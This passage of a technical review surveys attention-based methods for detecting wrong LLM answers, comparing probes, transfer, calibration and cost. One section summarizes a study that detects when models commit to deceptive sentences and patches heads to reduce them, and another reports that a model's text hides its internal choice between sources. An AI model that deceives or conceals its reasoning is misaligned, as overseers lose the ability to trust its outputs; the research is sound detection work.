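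Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on attention, but most attention detectors would have difficulty isolating the deciding token. The table sorts the main methods by the part of the text they read:

| Part of the text | Methods |
|---|---|
| Question only | Head Entropy on the question |
| A single position | First-layer entropy at the last token; attention to boxed image evidence at the end of the question |
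| A stretch of the answer | Lookback Lens; the disagreement measures of Matys and colleagues, over eight-token windows |
| The whole answer | Head Entropy on the answer; van Dijk's divergence from uniform attention; RAUQ; Sem-ASMI |
| Prompt and answer together | SinkProbe; LapEigvals; the attention score in LLM-Check |

RAUQ partly avoids the problem because a low confidence score at one token also lowers its scores for later tokens. SinkProbe avoids it least, because a short answer barely changes its score for the first token.

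Averaging does not always do much harm, though. Ostmeier and colleagues compared the average entropy of each head with its maximum and minimum, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. On TriviaQA, where answers had only seven to nine tokens, the AUROC was 0.92–0.94 whichever they used. The average did at least as well as the other two in every test. But the most extreme token isn't necessarily the one that decides the answer, so the comparison doesn't measure how well the deciding token would do by itself.

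### How much does the question alone predict?

A signal that exists before the model writes anything cannot depend on the wording of the answer. Ostmeier and colleagues trained Head Entropy, their probe based on how widely each head spreads its attention, on the tokens of the prompt alone. It predicted whether the coming answer would be correct with an average AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.88 in their main test. A probe trained on the model's hidden states for the same tokens did worse on all three datasets:

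| Dataset | Head Entropy, prompt only | Hidden states, prompt only |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| MedMCQA | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| HotpotQA | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Much of the signal is therefore available before the model answers. The simplest explanation is that the probe detects difficult questions, perhaps because attention to an obscure name differs from attention to a famous one. Some of this signal could still reflect whether learned knowledge supports the answer, because a question about a famous person is difficult only if the model hasn't learned the fact. But the probe could also respond to the question's topic, length or format.

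Ostmeier and colleagues suggest using such a score, which depends only on the question, to send hard questions to a more capable model. It suits that purpose, but it cannot judge individual answers. If the model answers a question with 1974 and then, asked again, with 1968, both answers get the same score. A useful test of any detector would be to sample several answers to each question and compare the detector's scores for right and wrong answers to the same question. A question-only score would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on this test, so any higher AUROC would have to come from the answer.

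The low result on HotpotQA is surprising because its prompts contain the passages that hold the answer, so we might expect attention over the prompt to show whether the heads found the evidence. But the passages come first and the question last, and a token can't attend to anything after it. Most of the roughly 1,240 attention rows in the average come from tokens before the question, and those rows can't show whether a head found the evidence needed to answer it. Averaging only from the question onwards would be a better test.

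Ostmeier and colleagues also observe that the question seems to predict more in larger models. For Qwen3, the average AUROC rises from 0.72 with 1.7 billion parameters to 0.76 with 8 billion and 0.81 with 32 billion. The average for the largest model may be too high because it leaves out HotpotQA, the hardest of the three tests to predict. The averages for the two Llama models include all three tests, and they are 0.68 for the smaller model and 0.73 for the larger.

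### The order of events across layers

Even at the deciding token, a difference in attention could appear before or after the model comes to prefer an answer. *Hidden Commitment* (Assefa and Cho, 2026) provides some early evidence on which comes first. Assefa and Cho gave a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, two documents that support incompatible answers to a question, such as 1922 and 1985 for the year Ireland became independent.

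They first looked for a direction in the model's vectors that tracks which document the model follows. They averaged the vectors over the tokens that state the answer, separately for responses that followed each document, and took the difference between the two averages. On new questions, this direction identified the chosen document with an AUROC of 0.994, using vectors from layer 13 of 24.

The averaged vectors behind that figure include positions where the model had already started writing its answer. They may partly reflect a choice already visible in the text, so the figure doesn't show that the model had committed before it answered. Vectors from the end of the prompt predicted the choice much less well.

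An intervention gives better evidence that the direction influences the choice. Assefa and Cho added the direction to the model's vectors at the end of the prompt and around the start of the answer. This raised the share of answers based on the second document from 51.5% to 74.7%. Subtracting the direction lowered it to 32.2%, and adding a random direction left it between 51.0% and 52.3%.

They then compared when three signals appear across the layers, using 30 questions:

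| Signal | Median layer of onset |
|---|---|
| Logit-lens margin between the two answers' first tokens | 4.5 |
| Activity of feed-forward neurons linked to the choice | 11 |
| Difference in attention only | 15 |

Taken at face value, these medians suggest that the model already favours an answer by layer 5, and that the difference in attention ten layers later is either a consequence of that preference or a separate process. A detector based on that difference could still warn of an error before the model outputs the token, because all 24 layers run first. But the detector would give little reason to think that the heads show a search for evidence.

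Assefa and Cho say little about how they defined onset or the attention-only difference, and they report no measure of the variation between questions. The early onset of the token margin may also be partly an artefact. If onset means the first layer where the margin favours the eventual answer, a meaningless margin between two candidates would meet that definition at the first layer for about half of the questions. Requiring the margin to keep its sign through all later layers, as in the library example, would largely remove this problem.

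The model also can't use the documents without moving information from them to the answer position. Feed-forward layers can't move information between positions, so an early preference based on the documents would need some earlier step that can. Some of this model's layers use Gated DeltaNet instead of ordinary attention. Those layers could have moved the information, but they have no softmax attention rows to record.

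Ordinary attention also seems to contribute before layer 15. When Assefa and Cho copied activity between runs with the documents in opposite orders, a single head in layer 11 restored about 65% of the neuron signal on average, over 14 pairs. They call this result preliminary. It suggests that a head can help route information about the source before their attention-only measure shows a difference.

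The experiment also doesn't directly test guessing, because a document supports each answer. It does show that the final text can reveal little about a choice between sources. When told to describe any disagreement before answering, the model did so in only 35.3% of 1,500 responses.

### What individual heads show during reasoning

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Where CoT Reasoning Commits*, tracked individual heads through a chain of reasoning. At each step, they converted a head's activity into scores for the possible answers and computed the entropy of those scores. A head whose scores correspond to probabilities of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 for four options has an entropy of 0.59 nats, while one that assigns equal probability to all four has an entropy of 1.39 nats.

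The entropy traces concern what a head contributes to the choice, which differs from how its attention is distributed, the quantity that attention entropy measures. For example, a head can put all its attention on one sentence that doesn't favour any option, or spread its attention over ten sentences that all favour the same one.

Zhang and colleagues found two kinds of head in models from the Llama and Qwen families, which they call Steadfast Heads and Wavering Heads. Steadfast Heads had low entropy throughout and kept the same top option. Wavering Heads had high entropy throughout, and their scores were flat or kept changing. Training just 30 Wavering Heads, with the rest of the model frozen, recovered over 98% of the performance gain from training the whole model. Training Steadfast Heads helped much less.

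The result shows which heads are worth training, but not whether a wavering head is a sign of a wrong answer. If a head wavers on every question, its wavering can't be used to tell a guess from a supported answer. A steady head might have found the answer, or it might favour whichever option is listed first. Changing the order of the options would help separate these cases.

The traces could still provide a better measure of disagreement than attention rows do. Two Steadfast Heads can each have low entropy but favour different options, and their separate entropies don't show this difference. Applying the formula for head disagreement to the heads' answer probabilities would show it, and would also bring the measure closer to the ensemble argument, which is about disagreement between predictions.

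Merrill and Srivastava tested whether attention can identify the moment of commitment. They recorded attention from the last token of each sentence and trained a classifier to predict whether that sentence was a commitment point. For each test, they trained it on four of their five situations and evaluated it on the remaining one. The table gives the range of AUROC over the four models:

| Information used | AUROC |
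|---|---|
| Words in the current sentence | 0.482–0.544 |
| How concentrated attention is | 0.573–0.642 |
| Where attention goes (current sentence or earlier text) | 0.648–0.721 |
| All attention features | 0.641–0.729 |

Where the heads attended was thus more informative than how concentrated their attention was. The most useful features recorded changes from earlier sentences rather than absolute levels. This supports comparing a head with its own recent behaviour. However, a moderate AUROC for deception is only indirect evidence about factual answers.

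The features include the standard deviation of these quantities across heads and layers. This is related to head disagreement but differs from it, because two heads can be equally concentrated on different tokens.

The same study found that some heads help produce the commitment. The researchers selected 0.8–8.3% of each model's heads and replaced their activity with activity from an honest continuation of the same text. In the situation used to select the heads, this lowered the probability of the deceptive sentence, measured as a geometric mean per token, by 45.5–75.4%.

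Strong attention to a sentence is not enough to establish that the sentence has a causal effect. In an analysis of legal reasoning, *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes* found only a weak correlation between attention weights and the causal importance of sentences. It measured importance by resampling, a method adapted from *Thought Anchors* (2025).

### Attention at the answer when the evidence is known

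*Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026) uses a task in which the researcher knows exactly how much evidence supports each answer. The model sees one letter per turn and must say which of two target letters appeared more often. In the basic version, there are 40 letters, 22 of one target and 18 of the other. Every letter should influence the answer equally, wherever it appears.

Xue and colleagues regressed the model's final preference on the letters it had seen to measure how much each position actually influenced that preference. They also recorded attention at the answer boundary, the position from which the model produces its answer. They tested seven models and obtained attention data for four.

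When the models answered directly, the last few letters had far more influence than the rest, and in most conditions the models did no better than a coin flip by average log probability. When they reasoned first, they performed better and the letters had nearly equal influence. Yet attention at the answer boundary hardly changed. In both cases, attention to the original letters fell mostly on the first and last ones.

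The reasoning texts suggest why. In the examples Xue and colleagues examined, the model went back through the letters and wrote down intermediate counts, and the answer position then attended partly to those counts. The researchers did not alter the counts to check that the answer depended on them. Still, the results indicate that a detector that looks for attention to evidence only at the final answer would have trouble distinguishing an answer that used all 40 letters from one that relied on the last few.

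For this comparison, Xue and colleagues averaged only the smallest set of heads that accounted for at least 90% of the attention to letters, because many heads have functions unrelated to the letters. They chose the set on separate conversations so that the choice could not inflate the result. Using only these heads makes the measure easier to interpret, but they were selected by how much they attend to the evidence, and the answer may depend on other heads, including some that attend to only a few letters.

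In a second experiment, the models played ten games of 20 letters in one conversation and were told after each game whether their answer was right. They became more confident but assigned less probability to the correct answer. Between the first three games and the last three, attention entropy in the selected heads fell from 0.630 to 0.607, on a scale where 1 is an even spread over all the text. The share of attention on the current game's letters, averaged over all heads in the recorded layers, fell from 4.45% to 3.79%.

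More concentrated attention therefore accompanied worse answers, contrary to the argument behind Head Entropy. The attention also moved away from the evidence, as the sink account of guessing would predict. But the conversation grew longer with every game, and this alone could explain both changes. For example, if a head always puts half its attention on the first token, the sink, and spreads the rest evenly, its entropy on the same scale falls from 0.600 with 1,000 tokens of text to 0.581 with 5,000. An even spread would also give twenty letters a smaller share of attention in a longer text.

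Padding the early games with irrelevant text would keep the length constant. A researcher could then use the task to test both signs of guessing by keeping the number of letters the same, varying the lead of the more frequent letter from two to eight, and measuring sink mass and head disagreement at the answer boundary. If either signal reflects the strength of the evidence, it should change steadily with the lead, even among correct answers.

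## Do attention signals add to the model's own probabilities, and do they carry over to other tasks and models?

The probabilities a model gives to the tokens of its answer are already a sign of uncertainty, and recording them takes almost no extra computation. Attention is worth measuring only if it reveals errors that these probabilities miss. Few studies test this directly, and the gains they report are small or hard to separate from the effect of answer length. Attention probes also do worse on types of questions they weren't trained on, and researchers have to train a new probe for each model.

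### What a fair comparison requires

A fair test uses the same answers and the same labels throughout. A researcher trains one classifier on output probabilities and another on those probabilities plus attention features, then compares the two on new questions:

gain = AUROC(probabilities + attention) − AUROC(probabilities)

Two signals can be equally accurate and still contain different information, so comparing attention alone with probability alone does not show whether attention adds anything. Suppose each has an AUROC of 0.80, with normally distributed noise of the same size. If their noise is independent, the best combination reaches 0.88. If their noise has a correlation of 0.9, it reaches only 0.81.

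A fair comparison also needs more than one raw probability per answer, because an attention probe can learn from a thousand numbers. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) computes seven statistics from the model's output for each answer token, including the token's probability, its rank and the 50 largest probabilities at that position. It then takes their mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum over the answer, giving 224 candidate features. To test whether attention features improve a classifier, the paper resamples the test data 100,000 times and scores the classifier with and without them on each sample.

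*Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach. It records token probabilities, each layer's contribution and attention distributions in a single pass, so all the features describe the same answer.

### Confidence at the first answer token

One of the simplest baselines reads the model's confidence at a single position. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, take the first token of the answer that carries content, skipping punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:". They rescale the 100 largest next-token probabilities at that position to sum to one, and compute:

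first-token confidence = 1 − entropy / log 100

If the model gives "1974" a probability of 0.9 and "1968" a probability of 0.1, the entropy is 0.325 and the confidence is 0.93. An even split between the two years gives a confidence of 0.85.

They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA, without passages. The main rival was semantic agreement, which samples ten more answers and measures how many have the same meaning as the original one. The table gives the average AUROC over the three models:

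| Method | Answers generated per question | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 1 | 0.875 | 0.764 |
| Semantic agreement | 11 | 0.839 | 0.748 |
| Agreement in exact wording | 11 | 0.834 | 0.748 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 1 | 0.705 | 0.695 |

Across both datasets, first-token confidence had an average AUROC of 0.820 and semantic agreement 0.793. The difference was statistically significant in only three of the six model-dataset pairs, so the safer conclusion is that the two are about equally good. Combining them raised the AUROC by an average of 0.021, which suggests that sampling mostly repeats information already in the first token.

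The method depends on the first token deciding the answer. If both candidate dates for the library start with the token "19", the confidence will be close to 1 even if the model is undecided between them. The method also can't detect errors the model makes with high confidence.

Gabriel and Wang did not test attention features, and their results can't be compared directly with those for Head Entropy, the probe based on how widely each head spreads its attention, because the tests differ. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, first-token confidence had an AUROC of 0.794 in Gabriel and Wang's test, while Head Entropy had 0.94 in its own. But Head Entropy was trained on 50,000 labelled answers, which were marked correct only if they exactly matched the reference. The model got 45% of the questions right by that standard, compared with 64% when Gabriel and Wang used another language model as the judge.

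### Comparisons within one study

Two experiments from earlier sections come closest to measuring how much attention signals add to the model's own probabilities. Attention weights improved RAUQ's ranking of answers but also made it more sensitive to answer length. After accounting for output probabilities, Sem-ASMI predicted errors weakly at best. Sem-ASMI is also computed by disabling heads, so it gives only indirect evidence about attention weights.

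Ostmeier and colleagues compared Head Entropy with other methods on the same answers. It beat the best of the untrained scores, which included token probability and output entropy, by 0.07–0.21. Some of that lead probably comes from Head Entropy being trained on labels. Its average lead was about 0.02 over Lookback Lens and a probe on the final layer's hidden states, which also used a trained logistic regression. They did not report a probe that combined attention with token probability.

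Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, came closer to such a test. Their detector, UHead, is a small transformer that reads the attention from each generated token to the few tokens before it, together with the largest next-token probabilities. It judges individual claims in longer texts, such as biographies written by Mistral-7B. They trained the same kind of detector on different features and measured the area under the precision–recall curve (PR-AUC), which rewards finding false claims without flagging many true ones:

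| Features | PR-AUC on biographies |
|---|---|
| Attention and probabilities | 0.642 |
| Lookback Lens ratios | 0.609 |
| Attention, probabilities and hidden states | 0.589 |
| Hidden states | 0.582 |

Attention features did better than hidden states here, and adding hidden states to the best combination made it worse. Shelmanov and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which began after one to three passes through the training data in detectors with hidden states. But the table has no row for probabilities alone, so it doesn't show how much attention added to them. Shelmanov and colleagues also tuned each detector on the same biographies that produced these scores.

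Some evidence suggests that a model's inner layers contain information about correctness that its output lacks. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain et al., 2025) applied the logit lens to every layer and trained classifiers on statistics of the resulting next-token probabilities. In all six models, features from the inner layers predicted correctness better than features from the final layer. However, the inner layers supply many more features, and the most important individual features came from the final layer. The study did not use attention to predict correctness, so it leaves open whether attention contains the same extra information.

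Other comparisons can't show whether attention signals add to the model's own probabilities. Binkowski and colleagues compared SinkProbe with six other attention methods, and Matys and colleagues compared attention measures with one another. Van Dijk includes methods that use output probabilities, although he copied their scores from other papers. On HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, his probe has an AUROC of 0.78 and perplexity has 0.55, but the perplexity score comes from an experiment by Bazarova and colleagues, and perplexity involves no training on labelled answers.

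### What else could a probe be detecting?

Answer length can change an attention statistic even when the evidence and the model's use of it stay the same. Suppose the passage about the library is in the prompt, and one head puts 0.8 of its weight on the passage when the model writes the year and 0.1 at every other token. If the model answers "1974", the head's average attention to the passage is 0.8. If it answers "The Harlow Street library opened in 1974.", which is eight tokens long, the average drops to (0.8 + 7 × 0.1) / 8, or 0.19, although the answer is equally well supported. If long answers are more often wrong in the training data, a probe can learn to treat the lower average as a sign of error.

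Gabriel and Wang checked for this problem by comparing answers that were equally correct. Among these answers, first-token confidence had almost no correlation with length on PopQA (−0.02 to −0.04), but a weak correlation of about −0.18 remained on TriviaQA in two of the three models. The same check would be easy to run on an attention probe.

Question difficulty is harder to rule out as an explanation for the probe's performance. On TriviaQA, van Dijk's features gave an AUROC of 0.767 when computed on the prompt alone, 0.871 on the answer alone and 0.822 on both. So the answer contains extra information, but a large part of the probe's performance could come from detecting hard questions. Output probabilities also tend to be lower on hard questions, which is another reason to test what attention adds to them.

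The prompt template sets the answer's format, and graders may count a departure from that format as an error. Van Dijk told models to answer TruthfulQA questions with a single letter and marked any response without one as wrong, so a probe could score well partly by detecting responses that ignored the instruction. The template can also put extra text next to the answer. Ostmeier and colleagues asked models to write a certainty from 0 to 100 after each answer. If their averages over the answer include that line, Head Entropy might be detecting the model's stated certainty.

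Labels from a model judge add more error. If half of the answers are wrong and the judge mislabels 10% of both right and wrong answers at random, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 0.90. Systematic mistakes are more worrying because they can raise the score. Shelmanov and colleagues used GPT-4o to label both the training and the test claims, so a detector that learned GPT-4o's errors would score higher by repeating them. Their labels, like most in this research, record whether a claim is true, not whether it is supported.

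### Transfer to other questions

A detector that works only on the dataset it was trained on has limited use, because real questions don't come from one dataset. Ostmeier and colleagues therefore trained probes on one of their three datasets and tested them on the others. The table gives the average AUROC on the unfamiliar datasets:

| Model | Head Entropy | Lookback Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 | 0.65 |
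| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.70 |

The paper reports this as an 8.5% advantage for Head Entropy, which is a relative difference. The absolute difference is 0.06. It is 0.12 for the smallest Qwen model but only 0.01 for the largest.

The lookback ratio depends on prompt length, which may be part of the explanation. If a head's attention to the prompt rises from 0.80 to 0.95 after five generated tokens, its ratio rises from 0.44 to 0.79 with a 25-token prompt, as in TriviaQA. With a 1,243-token prompt, as in HotpotQA, the ratio rises only from 0.02 to 0.07. A coefficient learned on short prompts would therefore give this head much less influence on long ones. Entropy also depends on length, but perhaps less so when a few large weights dominate the row.

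Both methods lose a lot of accuracy on unfamiliar datasets. Head Entropy's average falls from 0.88 on familiar datasets to 0.76, a loss of about a third of its margin over chance. For Llama-3.1-8B, it falls from 0.85 to 0.68, a loss of about half. An untrained score such as token probability has no coefficients that could fail to transfer. Since Head Entropy led the untrained scores by 0.07–0.21 on familiar data and lost 0.12 on average, its lead could disappear in some cases. The transfer test did not include token probability, so this is a guess.

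UHead transferred better, though to more similar tasks. Shelmanov and colleagues trained it on biographies and tested it on texts about seven other topics, such as cities, films and inventions:

| Method | Biographies | Average of seven other topics |
|---|---|---|
| UHead | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Probe on hidden states (SAPLMA) | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Best untrained score, based on token probabilities | 0.50 | 0.28 |
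| Random | 0.29 | 0.15 |

These are PR-AUC values, which fall when false claims are rarer, so the drop between the columns overstates the loss. The ranking is more informative, and UHead beat the best untrained score on every topic. A version for Gemma-2-9B, trained only on English biographies, also beat the untrained scores on biographies in Russian, Chinese and German. But all of these prompts ask for text about a famous person, place or thing, so we don't know whether UHead would transfer from biographies to maths problems or to questions about a passage.

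Van Dijk did not test transfer between datasets, but he compared the heads that his probe selected for each dataset. No head was selected for all four datasets in any of the three models. The closest was a head in the last layer of Mistral-7B, which was selected for three. This is some reason to doubt that the probes would transfer, but it isn't proof, because many heads seem to carry overlapping information.

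### Transfer to other models

Van Dijk found no head that was selected in all three models (Llama, Qwen and Mistral). He counted heads in different models as the same if they had the same layer number and position within the layer.

This is a weak test of whether the models work differently, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping heads 5 and 12, along with their matrices, leaves a model's output unchanged. Even if three models had heads with the same functions, we would have no reason to expect them at the same positions. If a probe picked a tenth of the heads at random in each model, we would expect all three to share fewer than one of Llama-3.2-3B's 672 heads.

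This result means that a probe for one model can't be copied to another unchanged. Matching heads across models by what they do might work better. RAUQ already selects heads by how much they attend to the previous token, so it needs no labels for a new model, and first-token confidence doesn't require selecting heads.

Fine-tuning could also make a probe out of date. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) added a training penalty that spreads activity more evenly over the heads, where a head's activity is one minus its sink mass. In small models trained this way, the pattern of active heads changed more from one dataset to another. A probe trained on sink statistics from before fine-tuning would probably need new coefficients.

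### Are the predicted probabilities reliable?

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by their predicted probability of being right, takes the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps. An ECE of 0.05 means the predictions are off by about five percentage points on average.

Ostmeier and colleagues found that logistic regression probes typically had an ECE below 0.17, and Head Entropy's ECE was often well below 0.10. Scores taken directly from the model's output had a much higher ECE. Van Dijk's probe had an ECE of 0.04–0.10 on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and GSM8K, and 0.20–0.22 on TruthfulQA. With only 272 TruthfulQA questions, each test fold has about 54 answers spread across ten bins. With five or six answers per bin, chance variation could easily produce an ECE above 0.1.

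Low calibration error doesn't show that a probe can tell right answers from wrong ones, because a probe that always predicts the overall share of right answers is also well calibrated. Token probability might also have much lower calibration error if researchers rescaled it using the same labels as the probe.

A probe may also be poorly calibrated on a new dataset even if it still ranks answers well. Llama-3.2-3B answered 43% of MedMCQA questions correctly but 17% of HotpotQA questions. If a probe trained on MedMCQA still predicted an average of 43% on HotpotQA, its ECE would be at least 0.26, whatever its AUROC. The transfer results for Head Entropy include only AUROC, so they don't show whether its probabilities remain calibrated.

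### Newer attention designs

Sink statistics assume that a head puts spare attention on a token. Several recent models give heads another way to do nothing. Fu and colleagues show how sink mass relates to two of these alternatives. If the BOS token's value vector is close to zero, a head's output is approximately:

output = (1 − sink mass) × weighted average of the content tokens' values

The factor 1 − sink mass therefore acts as a gate that controls how much of the content gets through. In support of this, they found that setting the first token's value vector to zero barely affected performance.

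| Design | Does BOS sink mass still exist? | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Learned sink logit (gpt-oss) | Yes, but it leaves out the share that the learned term absorbs | The learned term's share, plus any weight on the BOS token |
| Gated attention (Qwen3-Next) | Yes, but it is usually small and no longer shows how active the head is | The gate's value, combined with any remaining sink mass |
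| Linear attention (most layers of Kimi K3) | No, because there are no softmax weights | The size of the layer's output, or its gates |

In gpt-oss, a learned number called the sink logit sets the size of the extra term in each head's softmax. The total weight left for the tokens is σ(LSE − sink logit), where σ is the sigmoid function and LSE is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated token scores. In the first section's example, the tokens kept a total weight of 0.17, so the equivalent of sink mass is 0.83. The learned term doesn't always fully replace the first token as a sink. Fu and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V4 has such a term but still puts substantial attention on the first token, so a detector should add the term's weight to the first token's.

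Gated attention multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026) cite an experiment by Qiu and colleagues in which gating reduced average attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. Gating had no such effect in Rizwan and colleagues' own test, but their models had only about a million parameters.

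With a gate, an attention row can be misleading. A head might put 0.9 of its weight on "1974" while its gate is 0.05, so almost nothing reaches the output. Measures of head disagreement would still count this row as much as any other. Multiplying each head's content mass by its gate would be a reasonable correction. Some versions have a separate gate for each element of the output vector, and those gates would first need to be averaged. Nobody seems to have tested whether gate values predict wrong answers.

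Linear attention is a larger change, because its layers update a fixed-size matrix with every token instead of comparing the current token with each earlier one. According to Rizwan and colleagues, 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3 work this way, and the other 24 use gated attention. A detector that needs attention rows could use only those 24.

Something like an attention row can sometimes be reconstructed. In the simplified linear layer that Rizwan and colleagues use, the matrix fades a little at each step before the layer adds the new token. The output is still a weighted sum of earlier value vectors, and each weight depends on how well the query matches the key and how much the token has faded since. If 10% fades at each step, a token 20 steps back keeps 12% of its original weight. But these weights can be negative and don't have to sum to one, so entropy and sink mass have no direct equivalent.

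### Cost and access

Attention features can take little computation once the attention weights are available, but fast implementations don't store them. The widely used FlashAttention processes the attention matrix in blocks and discards each block. At two bytes per weight, storing all the weights for a model with 1,024 heads would take about 3.2 gigabytes for a text of 1,250 tokens and about 205 gigabytes for one of 10,000. Ostmeier and colleagues estimate that Head Entropy adds less than 1% to the computation needed to run a model, assuming the softmax weights are already available.

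Some statistics don't need the full matrix. Fu and colleagues recover sink mass from the LSE, which FlashAttention computes anyway:

sink mass = exp(score of the BOS token − LSE)

This takes one extra query-key product per head and position. Their training method, which uses the formula throughout, added less than 2% to training time. The same formula gives the weight on any other single token, such as the previous token that RAUQ uses. The 2-Rényi entropy equals twice the LSE minus the LSE of the doubled scores, so computing it would take a second pass of the attention step.

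Head disagreement has no such shortcut, because it compares the weights of different heads token by token. But measuring it at one answer position requires only one row of attention weights per head. For a text of 1,250 tokens, these rows take up about 2.6 megabytes, and a researcher can recompute them from the stored keys.

UHead, a complete detector with about 10 million parameters, added 5% to the time needed to generate and score texts, not counting the step that splits texts into claims. The best untrained method in the same study added 8.6%. First-token confidence adds almost no time, while semantic agreement requires ten extra answers and a second model to compare their meanings.

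Access is often a bigger obstacle than computation. Only people who can run a model themselves can get its attention weights, which excludes outside users of most commercial systems. Some of those systems return token probabilities, though not necessarily the 100 per position that first-token confidence uses. A researcher could instead have an open-weight model read the answer and record that model's attention, and *FlashAttention with Statistics* computes its features from a proxy model. Such features may still predict errors, but they describe the model that reads the answer rather than the one that wrote it, as in LLM-Check's tests on text from other models.
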